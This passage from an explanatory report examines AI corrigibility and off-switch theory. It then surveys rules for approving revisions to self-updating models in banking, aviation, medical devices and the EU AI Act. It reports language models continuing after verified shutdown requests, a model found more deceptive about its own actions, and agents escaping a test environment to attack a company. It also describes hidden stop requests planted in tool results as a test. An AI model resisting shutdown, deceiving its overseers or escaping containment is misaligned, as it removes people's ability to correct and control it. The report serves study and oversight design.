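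Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and the human judges wrongly 10% of the time. Then

acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

deferring = 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

The cases in which the human stops the action are worth 0, so they drop out of the second line. Deferring is clearly the best option. Now suppose the system revises its model, and the new one puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.99:

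acting = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7

deferring = 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−20) ≈ 8.9

The system now expects to do better by acting alone, although the human's judgement is as good as before. An objection from the human meant an 86% chance that the action was bad under the old model, but means only an 8% chance under the new one. The system would still expect going ahead despite the objection to be worth 7.5.

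All of this holds whether or not the revision was right, so a wrong revision can remove the check that would have caught it. If the true probability is still 0.6, the system will lose 2 on average each time it acts, when it could have gained 4.6 by deferring.

In this example, the robot no longer has a reason to defer once the probability of the good outcome exceeds about 94.7%. If the human made mistakes only 1% of the time, that threshold would be about 99.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain and the human can err, the robot has no reason to defer. Sometimes that is desirable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

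Their calculations for fallible humans assumed a bell-shaped distribution of beliefs and a particular pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, including those in the example above.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

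### When the system is wrong about what people might want

These results assume that the system's list of possible goals includes the right one. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when it does not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.)

In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the −50 appears as +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of all cases the human loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5, while the largest possible gain is 2. Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because the risky action is best under every goal it considers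 possible.

Hard-coding the system to obey the switch helped. The human could order the safe action and then shut down any system that disobeyed, which gave an average value of 0.9. But the loss returned when Carey gave the system a way to bypass the switch. When he instead rewarded the system for shutting down, it shut down even when it was working properly. Compensating it for whatever it would lose by shutting down worked if bypassing the switch left it slightly worse off, but failed if bypassing the switch brought a small gain.

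In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers people's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences. They proved that with a correct model, the second robot does better whenever the human is less than perfectly rational. In their simulations, however, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient and still eventually reached the best possible performance.

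A system may disobey an order because its model lacks the feature that explains the order. Suppose the pump company's scheduling system assumes that the manager cares only about failure rates, and has to choose among pumps with rates of 6%, 4% and 2%. The manager orders an overhaul of the 4% pump because it supplies a hospital. If the system infers that she prefers high rates, it will choose the 6% pump, and if it infers that she prefers low ones, the 2% pump. No preference for higher or lower rates makes the 4% pump the best choice, so the system will treat the order as a mistake. A revision that dropped the hospital variable to simplify the model would have this effect even if the model's failure forecasts stayed accurate.

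Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect when the robot's model lacks a feature. The robot obeys during a trial period. For each order, it finds the human preferences that make that order most probable, ignoring all other evidence, and works out what it would have done based on them. If the model is complete, this action should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model probably lacks a feature and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this method improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

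Carey found a case that such a check would miss. Suppose the system's model merges two actions, "shut down" and "continue", into one. The system will appear to predict every order correctly because it can't distinguish the two, and after the trial period it may always continue, even when ordered to shut down. Someone who can see the original orders therefore needs to check revisions that merge categories.

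Even with a good model, a system can't always identify a person's goal from their behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a case where every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another possible goal. Watching a perfectly rational human act can't make the system certain which of the two is the true goal. For example, if the oldest pumps are also the most expensive to repair in an emergency, a manager who always overhauls them first may want fewer failures or lower costs. This is the identifiability problem applied to goals instead of parameters.

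### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, makes a more general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. If a system defers to people because they know something about its goal that it does not, it may do better by learning what they know, after which it has no reason to defer.

In the worked example, deferring is worth 4.6 under the original model because the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the system could avoid being switched off, study people until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide. This would be worth 6 with perfect knowledge and 5.3 with a 5% error rate. A system that expects to become this accurate has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their game, which is that the human's use of the switch is the robot's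 only source of information about the goal.

Making the goal impossible to learn from people would not prevent this, because it would remove the system's only reason to defer, which is its belief that people's choices reflect the goal. Designers could instead make the system believe that people's choices suit several possible goals equally well. Yudkowsky replies that the system could then probably find an action that suits all of them better than anything people would do. For example, if the true goal might be either paperclips or staples, a universe half full of each would score better on average than any plausible human plan.

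The problem would be harmless if learning reliably led to the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but not about whether they want paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that it would also resist changes to its learning rule, for the same reason that a system with a fixed goal would resist a change to that goal.

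This is an informal argument about very capable systems that foresee what they will learn and can get that information without people's cooperation. It applies less to a repair scheduler that learns about the manager's wishes only when she approves or rejects its plans.

### Whether an agent would keep its goals

An agent that can edit its own code might also change its goal directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its future:

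| Type of agent | How it evaluates a change to itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | Adopts a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, overlooking the effect on its later actions | Is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | By its current goal, including the effect on its later actions | Makes only changes that serve the current goal |

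Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because a version of itself that no longer cared about winning would win fewer games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds without this condition.

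Preserving a system's goal is good only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specified the wrong goal and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. An agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns about people's values may modify itself to stop learning.

The theorem also does not cover de Blanc's problem, because Everitt and colleagues define goals over sequences of actions and inputs, which keep their meaning when the agent changes its model of the world. A goal such as "few failed pumps" may lose its meaning after such a change. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, whereas today's self-editing agents mostly try a change and check the test score.

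### Keeping people in charge of revisions

Carey would keep the authority to stop the system outside the model that might be wrong. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the same principle to self-modification. Every edit would have to maintain or improve performance and preserve the agent's ability to learn from correction, and the mechanism that enforces this would have to be somewhere the agent cannot edit.

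An outside gate can fail if the system finds a way around it, as in Carey's example, or if the gate's operators don't recognise a bad revision. Wang and colleagues add that feedback can lose its effect while the gate still works. For instance, an agent might edit its learning rule so that task rewards keep their full weight and human corrections get almost none. It would keep improving at its task, but the corrections would change very little.

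Wang and colleagues have thin evidence for this. In a small experiment on artificial data, which they describe as a toy illustration, a classifier that trained past a set limit had almost the same accuracy as one that stopped at the limit (91.5% against 91.7%), but improved less after a fixed correction, by 0.0044 instead of 0.0050. Both improvements have a reported spread of more than 0.003, so the difference could easily be noise.

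Designers could also keep the range of possible goals broad, since Milli and colleagues found that extra features do much less harm than missing ones. But designers can't include features they haven't thought of, and Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is computationally intractable. A broad range of goals doesn't guarantee caution either. In the worked example, the revised model still includes the bad outcome but gives it a probability of only 1%. Wang and colleagues warn that if a model is very flexible and corrections are few, the system can treat each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged.

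Another approach is to train the system to defer, so that its deference does not depend on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task reward, so that success at the task cannot compensate for violating them. It proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game where the agent sees only part of the situation, and that the probability of a violation stays bounded if the agent learns each objective with a small enough error. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal into one under which the system accepts updates.

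It is hard to know how well the training worked and whether its effects will survive later revisions. A bound that depends on a small learning error gives little assurance if the next revision increases the error. Self-revision has already weakened other trained behaviour. For example, the coding agent described earlier refused far fewer harmful requests after it built up a memory of ordinary tasks.

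### Evidence from real systems

The results on the off switch and goal preservation are theorems about idealised agents that maximise an explicit utility function. Carey's counterexamples and de Blanc's corridor are small constructed cases, and Milli and colleagues add simulations to their theorems. Today's language models have no explicit utility function that anyone can read, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how they respond to being told to stop.

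In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 shutdown tests on seven language models. They inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents at work and recorded how the models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. The tests compared different models, not one system before and after it revised itself, so they do not test the prediction that a system defers less when a revision makes it more confident.

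Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks at a computer's command line) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model continued even after confirming the signature. One model, Kimi K3, postponed a verified shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations do not establish why a model failed to stop.

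The team also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. Here the agent should have carried on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
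| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also generally the most likely to stop for hidden ones. Gemini stopped for most of the hidden requests, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check available, Fable 5 complied with every genuine request on these tasks. The runs with and without the check also differed in the number of points tested and the wording of the request, so the check may not explain the whole improvement.

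Training a system to stop whenever any text tells it to would let outsiders shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates the aim as appropriate behaviour in specified circumstances, because different situations may call for different responses to a shutdown request. For the pump company, the specification would include who may stop the scheduler and how the scheduler can verify their identity. A revision of the pump model should not be able to change either.

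## Rules that decide which changes need approval

A company cannot have people approve every change, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes have to wait for a person. Suppose the water company runs 40 models and each re-estimates its parameters once a month, which makes 480 changes a year. If an independent review takes three working days, the company needs six or seven full-time reviewers, who will spend most of their time on parameters that have barely changed.

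Existing rules use three tests to decide which changes need approval. Some rules sort changes by kind, for instance by requiring review of every structural revision but not of recalibration. Some require approval when the effect on the model's output exceeds a threshold. Others depend on whether someone authorised the change in advance, in a plan that describes it and sets the checks it has to pass. A change that needs fresh review or approval under the chosen rule is called a material change. Most regulators combine the tests, and the combination matters because the same revision can be material under one test and exempt under another.

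### Sorting changes by kind

Canada's Guideline E-23 will apply to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies from 1 May 2027. In it, OSFI lists the events that should prompt an independent review of a model. They include new models, modifications, breaches of performance limits, significant changes in the data and scheduled reviews. Modifications cover "changes to algorithms, parameters, or supporting operational components". This includes both a new rate and a new variable, so an institution can't skip the review on the grounds that it changed only a number. The depth of the review depends on the model's risk rating.

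An approval requirement is hard to apply to a model that updates itself every night, and firms asked during the consultation how they could meet it. OSFI replied, in the letter published with the guideline, that institutions should set internal criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, and should obtain approval before they implement a model change. So a bank can presumably let a credit model adjust itself nightly, but it has to decide beforehand how much adjustment counts as a material change.

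OSFI gives no number for this, so two banks with the same model could set very different limits, and a loose enough limit would exempt nearly every change. The criteria therefore deserve their own independent review, ideally by people who don't have to do the extra work a strict limit creates.

Aviation regulators classify AI systems by whether they keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train and then freeze before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained offline but not those that learn in use. Engineers can still change a learned system, but each change produces a new version that they can test before it flies. Aviation law already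 divides design changes into minor and major by whether they appreciably affect characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability.

The distinction between learning and learned systems differs from the one between parameter values and structure. A pump model that re-estimates r every night is a learning system, although its equation never changes. An agent that invents a new equation in the office and waits for someone to install it produces a learned system. The aviation distinction depends on whether anyone can test the exact version in service. This is probably the most cautious approach described here, but it prevents the system from adapting between versions.

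### Measuring the effect

The clearest numerical thresholds come from European banking. Some banks have permission to use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to stop paying and how much the bank would then lose. The bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted exposures, which are its loans scaled by these estimates. Lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold, so a bank has a reason to prefer model changes that make its loans look safer.

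Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014, as the EU adopted it in 2014, sets these thresholds for changes to such models:

| Effect of the change | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted exposures for credit risk fall by at least 1.5% across the whole bank | Get approval first |
| They fall by at least 15% among the loans that the model covers | Get approval first |
| They fall by at least 5% among the loans that the model covers | Notify the supervisor beforehand |
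| A smaller fall, or a rise | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

The bank calculates the effect of a change using the same loans at the same date, so growth in its lending can't offset a fall. Suppose it has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures and its mortgage model covers €40 billion of them. A change that lowers the mortgage exposures by €1.5 billion needs approval under the 1.5% rule, although that is less than 4% of the mortgage total. For a small model that covers €2 billion, the 15% rule applies first, at a reduction of €300 million.

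The regulation also requires approval for some kinds of change whatever their effect on the total. An annex lists them, including a new basic method for estimating losses and a change to the rating criteria that significantly alters the order in which the model ranks borrowers. The bank decides how to measure "significantly", so these rules still leave room for judgement. A bank that is unsure which category a change belongs to must choose the stricter one.

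An EU amendment in 2015 extended the regulation to models of market risk, with separate thresholds. The regulation had also covered banks' own models of operational risk, but EU legislation passed in 2024 ended their use for setting capital.

Thresholds work badly when a model changes in small steps. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, addressed this in 2023 in its supervisory statement SS1/23 and the accompanying policy statement, PS6/23. The PRA is concerned that a model which recalibrates itself can go through many small changes, none of which prompts a review, and end up materially different from the model the bank tested.

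Suppose a system starts with an assumed pump failure rate of 2% and lowers it by 2% of its current value every month. No single step comes near a 15% threshold, but the rate has fallen by almost 17% after nine months and by more than 21%, to 1.57%, after a year. The EU regulation forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones. That rule deals with a bank that is trying to avoid scrutiny, but when a model recalibrates itself there is no single large change to split, and each month's value may be a reasonable response to that month's data.

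The obvious remedy is to measure each change from the version that people last approved, called the reference version, instead of from last month's model. The pump model then crosses the 15% threshold in the ninth month, and a reviewer looks at the total change since the last approval. If the reviewer approves it, the new version becomes the reference.

### Authorising changes before they happen

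Makers of medical software generally had to submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they significantly changed an authorised device, which discouraged frequent improvement. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

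A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach. It states whether the change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same change or each site its own.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way in which updates reach users. A version that fails its tests does not go out.
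3. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of leaving the device alone, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also considers what happens when several changes combine.

For the pump model, the description might read "re-estimate r each month, keeping it between 1% and 2.5%". The protocol would say which pumps the company sets aside for testing and how accurate the new forecasts must be. The impact assessment would cover the risk that a lower rate leads to fewer inspections, making it harder to notice that the rate is too low.

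The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes. A good reason for the limit is that ten optional changes allow 1,024 versions of a device. Nobody is likely to test them all, so the manufacturer has to argue in the impact assessment that the changes do not interfere with one another.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which first set out the idea, gives an example of what a plan does and does not cover. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release a retrained version with fewer false alarms under the plan. If it finds that the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to claim this, it has to apply again, because the plan did not cover that use. Whether it has to apply again does not depend on how much of the software's internal structure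 changed.

An early case is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in 2020 with a plan for future modifications and cited it in its 2021 action plan for AI software. It is less clear whether these plans allow structural revision. The changes that the FDA's guidance presents as suitable are mostly retraining or modest extensions. A device may improve with new data of the same type, accept the same type of signal from a new source, or adapt to a particular group of patients.

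But the law does not limit a plan to parameter values. A manufacturer could list a structural revision if it could name the new variable and specify a convincing test. A plan probably could not cover a structure that a program has yet to invent, because the FDA would have nothing specific to assess. The public generally sees only a summary of the plan, not the full protocol. An outsider who reads "retrain the algorithm" in a summary could not tell whether the network's architecture may change along with its weights.

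Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems before it goes on the market. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

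An unplanned structural revision is therefore substantial only if it affects compliance or purpose. The legislators gave a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may do so. The requirements include accuracy, human oversight and the instructions given to deployers. If a new variable makes the instructions wrong, or leaves the maintenance manager unable to interpret the forecasts, there is a good case that the revision affects compliance even if accuracy improves.

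The AI Act's exemption resembles an FDA plan but differs in who checks it. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wants to make the changes also decides whether it has described them well enough. An authority may look at the documentation later, possibly after the system has changed many times.

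These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The listed uses include safety components in the water supply. A program that can shut down pumps to prevent an accident could well qualify, while one that only plans repairs may not.

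### Two pump changes under the three tests

Suppose the company has 1,000 new pumps, half in clean water and half in corrosive water. The current model gives each pump a 2% yearly failure rate, or 20 failures a year. The system proposes two of the revisions described earlier. One raises the rate to 3% for every new pump. The other adds a water variable, which gives a rate of 1% in clean water and 3% in corrosive water.

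The company also has a pre-authorised change plan. It lets the system set r anywhere between 1% and 2.5%, and add water quality to its equation if the new equation passes a test on pumps the system has not seen.

| Rule | New rate | New variable |
|---|---|---|
| Approve structural revisions | Goes ahead | Needs approval |
| Approve changes of 15% or more in total forecast failures | Needs approval (total rises 50%) | Goes ahead (total unchanged) |
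| Approve falls of 15% or more in total forecast failures | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Approve changes of 15% or more in any pump's forecast | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Approve anything outside the plan | Needs approval | Goes ahead if it passes the test |

The test by kind and the threshold on the total give opposite answers. The new variable raises or lowers every forecast by half, but the changes cancel, so the total is still 20. It also changes the order of the crew's work. A new pump in corrosive water, at 3%, now comes before a ten-year-old pump in clean water, at 2%, whereas the new rate leaves the order as it was. The EU's banking rule on ranking is useful here because it would catch the new variable even though the total has not moved.

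The EU thresholds count only decreases, which makes sense when the main worry is that a company will understate its risks. For the pumps, the company should count changes in both directions, because an overestimate wastes maintenance that other pumps may need.

The plan's answers depend entirely on what people wrote in it. If they had allowed r to reach 3.5% and left out water quality, both answers would have been reversed. This dependence is a strength if those people understood the model well. But a plan can also authorise a large change that nobody thought much about, and then the test on unseen pumps is the only protection.

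If the company required approval only for changes that are both structural and large, a system could still use the loophole described earlier, adding a variable with a coefficient of zero and raising the coefficient later. The company would do better to require approval when a revision is structural or changes the forecast for any sizeable group of pumps by at least 15% from the reference version. It can then exempt changes listed in its plan.

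### American banks without a fixed test

US regulators let banks choose their own test for which changes need approval. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to validate material changes to their models. The new, looser guidance treats the frequency and scope of changes as one of several factors that influence when and how often a bank validates a model. It has no list of changes or numerical threshold that would trigger approval.

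The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A bank could therefore let both pump changes through without review and face no consequences under the guidance itself. The argument for this approach is that banks differ widely and know their own models best, but the people who decide whether a change is material often want it to go ahead.

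The guidance in SR 26-2, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued jointly, leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, and in particular on banks' use of these kinds of AI.

There was still no sign of that request in early December 2026. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described it as planned and reported that examiners were meanwhile asking banks about matters such as human oversight and "kill switches". The FDIC has published its own request, which mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as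 AI threats grow*.

In November 2026, the OCC issued its own framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) creates no new requirements for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that most of the framework's language is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

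The OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking is based mainly on the principle that controls should grow with the harm a failure could cause. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to place a system in one of four risk tiers, including how far people can reverse its decisions and how much it does without human involvement. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

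The same reasoning is useful for approving changes. The three tests mostly concern the revision itself rather than what the model is for. A bad revision to the pump forecasts costs some money and can be undone if the company only uses them to order spare parts, but the same revision should need approval at a much lower threshold if the forecasts decide which hospital gets a backup pump. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may document a system's purpose, data access and points of human review again after a material change. The framework doesn't require this, so the bank still has to decide when to do it.

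### Revisions that nobody could list

A change plan cannot specify in advance which equation a search program will find or what edit an agent will make next to its own code.

Providers may be tempted to describe planned changes so broadly that the description covers everything, for example "improve the forecasts by any suitable method", which would make the approval almost meaningless. The FDA rules this out by insisting on specific changes, and the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes should be read the same way. But where providers assess their own documentation, vague descriptions may well be accepted.

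A better option is to approve limits instead of individual changes. The company could allow any equation that respects the kind of restrictions described earlier for equation searches and passes a test that the system cannot edit. A person would have to approve anything outside these limits. Mayer Brown describes a similar idea in the OCC's framework, under which banks may state a system's boundaries in terms that people can test. A bank may then treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This matters because any breach shows that the limit does not hold.

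Limits can fail too, because they exclude only the problems that people foresaw, and a new structure may cause others. For example, the coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests once it had a memory would have stayed within any limit that concerned only its programming work.

The remaining option is to treat every unlisted structure as a new model and review it in full. Reviewing every version that a system tries would be unworkable. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds in about two weeks. At three days per review, a reviewer would have needed more than a working year to check one new agent from each round. Full review becomes feasible if the system can experiment freely in isolation and only the version somebody wants to install needs approval. The rule should therefore apply to installation, and the company has to make sure that experimental versions cannot affect its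 pumps.

### Effects too small to cross a threshold

A revision can do serious harm while barely changing any average. Suppose the company's fleet has a forecast of 40 failures a year, and ten of its pumps supply hospitals. A revision lowers the forecast for these ten from 6% to 2%. The total falls by 0.4 failures, or 1%, far below a 15% threshold. But the crew used to visit the hospital pumps first, and may now not reach them at all.

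A separate threshold for the hospital pumps would catch this, if someone knows which groups matter. The company could also count changed decisions instead of changed forecasts. If ten pumps drop out of this year's repair plan, a reviewer can look at those ten and will probably notice what they have in common, even if nobody defined the group beforehand. But pumps near the cut-off will move in and out of the plan after almost any update, so the reviewer will also see many changes that don't matter.

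A more basic problem is that a threshold cannot catch harm that the company does not measure. A threshold on forecast accuracy, for example, cannot detect that a revised scheduler has started to send crews out at night or to delay its reports to the manager. The test by kind has an advantage here because it sends a structural revision to a person whatever its measured effect, and that person may think to check something that the company does not measure.

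### Approvals that outlive the system

An approval is a judgement about one version of a model, used for one purpose under certain conditions, so it can go out of date even if the company changes nothing.

Vendors are a common source of unapproved changes. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor can add AI features or switch the underlying model under a contract that predates the change. The bank may not know that it is using a different system from the one it approved. Polsinelli recommends contract terms that require vendors to give notice of material changes.

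Canadian firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after deploying them, because they often can't control when the updates arrive. OSFI did not grant one, but an institution may still adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a company that relies on a vendor's online service may have no practical way to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

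A system's permissions can change as well. Steptoe points out that giving an agent more authority or more access to customer data may materially alter its risk even if the model stays the same. None of the three tests will detect this if the company applies them only to the model. E-23 handles this better because OSFI expects institutions to update a model's risk rating when the model has materially changed "in substance or usage". If the water company starts to use its repair forecasts to set insurance premiums, it should treat that as a change that needs approval.

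Conditions can also change after a model is tested. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes through updates, prompts or third-party modifications. Pre-authorised plans have the same problem. A plan written for a fleet of steel pumps may contain pass marks that mean little once half the fleet is plastic, but every update that meets them will still go ahead.

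Unless they are intended for public authorities, systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin will come under those duties only after a significant change in design. A provider could therefore keep an old system outside the rules by making only modest changes to it. The provider may even put off a structural revision that would make the system safer, because that revision would bring the whole system under the rules.

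The company can limit most of these problems by writing each approval for a particular version, use and set of permissions, with an expiry date. When the version, use or permissions change, or the date passes, the approval lapses and the system goes back to its reference version until someone has reviewed it. The software that runs the model should enforce the expiry date, since an email reminder alone will achieve little.

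## Testing a revision before it replaces the old model

Suppose the water company's approval rule has held the new water variable for review. Both models forecast 20 failures a year among the 1,000 new pumps, but the current model spreads them evenly, while the proposed one puts three-quarters of them in corrosive water. The reviewer has to find out which distribution is right before deciding whether to install the variable.

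### From unused records to full use

The system found the new variable by searching the repair log, so a good score on that log is weak evidence for the revision. The first test should use records the system has never had access to. The company could withhold the records of a fifth of its pumps before the search begins, or it could wait for next year's failures. Waiting takes longer, but it ensures that the model was not tuned to the failures used to test it.

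The company should compare the new model's score with the scores of the current model and the reference version. OpenAI cancelled the release of its language model GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was more deceptive about what it had done and worse at staying within what the user had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026).

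If the new pump model passes, the company can run a silent trial, in which the new model makes forecasts during normal operation but the crew keeps following the old one. Over a year, the new model predicts 5 failures in clean water and 15 in corrosive water, while the old one predicts 10 in each. If the new model is right, a one-year trial has about a 70% chance of showing a significant difference (in a one-sided test at the 5% level), and a two-year trial about 94%. The trial can also expose practical faults, such as water readings that arrive late. It can't show what happens when people act on the new forecasts. And because the crew still chooses which pumps to overhaul using the old model, some failures that would have tested the new model never happen.

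In a limited release, the crew follows the new model at a few sites. This tests the whole process, but it rarely proves that the new model prevents failures. The company would need almost 11,000 pump-years under each model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5% with 80% power. A limited release is useful mainly because a bad revision does less damage at a few sites.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar stages for its language models. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and then the company releases it more broadly. The model needs a safety review before each new stage. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, objects that the company relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. "The time for trial and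 error is over," he wrote, as The Business Times reported in *‘Time for trial and error is over’* (2026). His objection is strongest where an early failure can be large. A burst pump at a trial site does little damage, but small stages give less protection if an agent can break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The water company should also decide before the release how many pump failures would end it. Suppose the release covers 250 new pumps in clean water and 250 in corrosive water, for which the new model forecasts ten failures a year. If the company withdraws the model at 16 failures in a year, it will withdraw a correct model about one time in 20. If failures are really twice as frequent as forecast, it will withdraw the model about 84% of the time. The company should put the number in writing, because people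 who have worked on a revision will find reasons to excuse the sixteenth failure.

When monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary during a model's training or testing, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is a good default because staff who are still unsure after half an hour are expected to stop.

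### How repeated approvals go wrong

A test at the 5% level approves a useless revision one time in 20. This may be acceptable if a team proposes one revision a year, but an automated system could propose 20 in an afternoon. If all 20 are useless and the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

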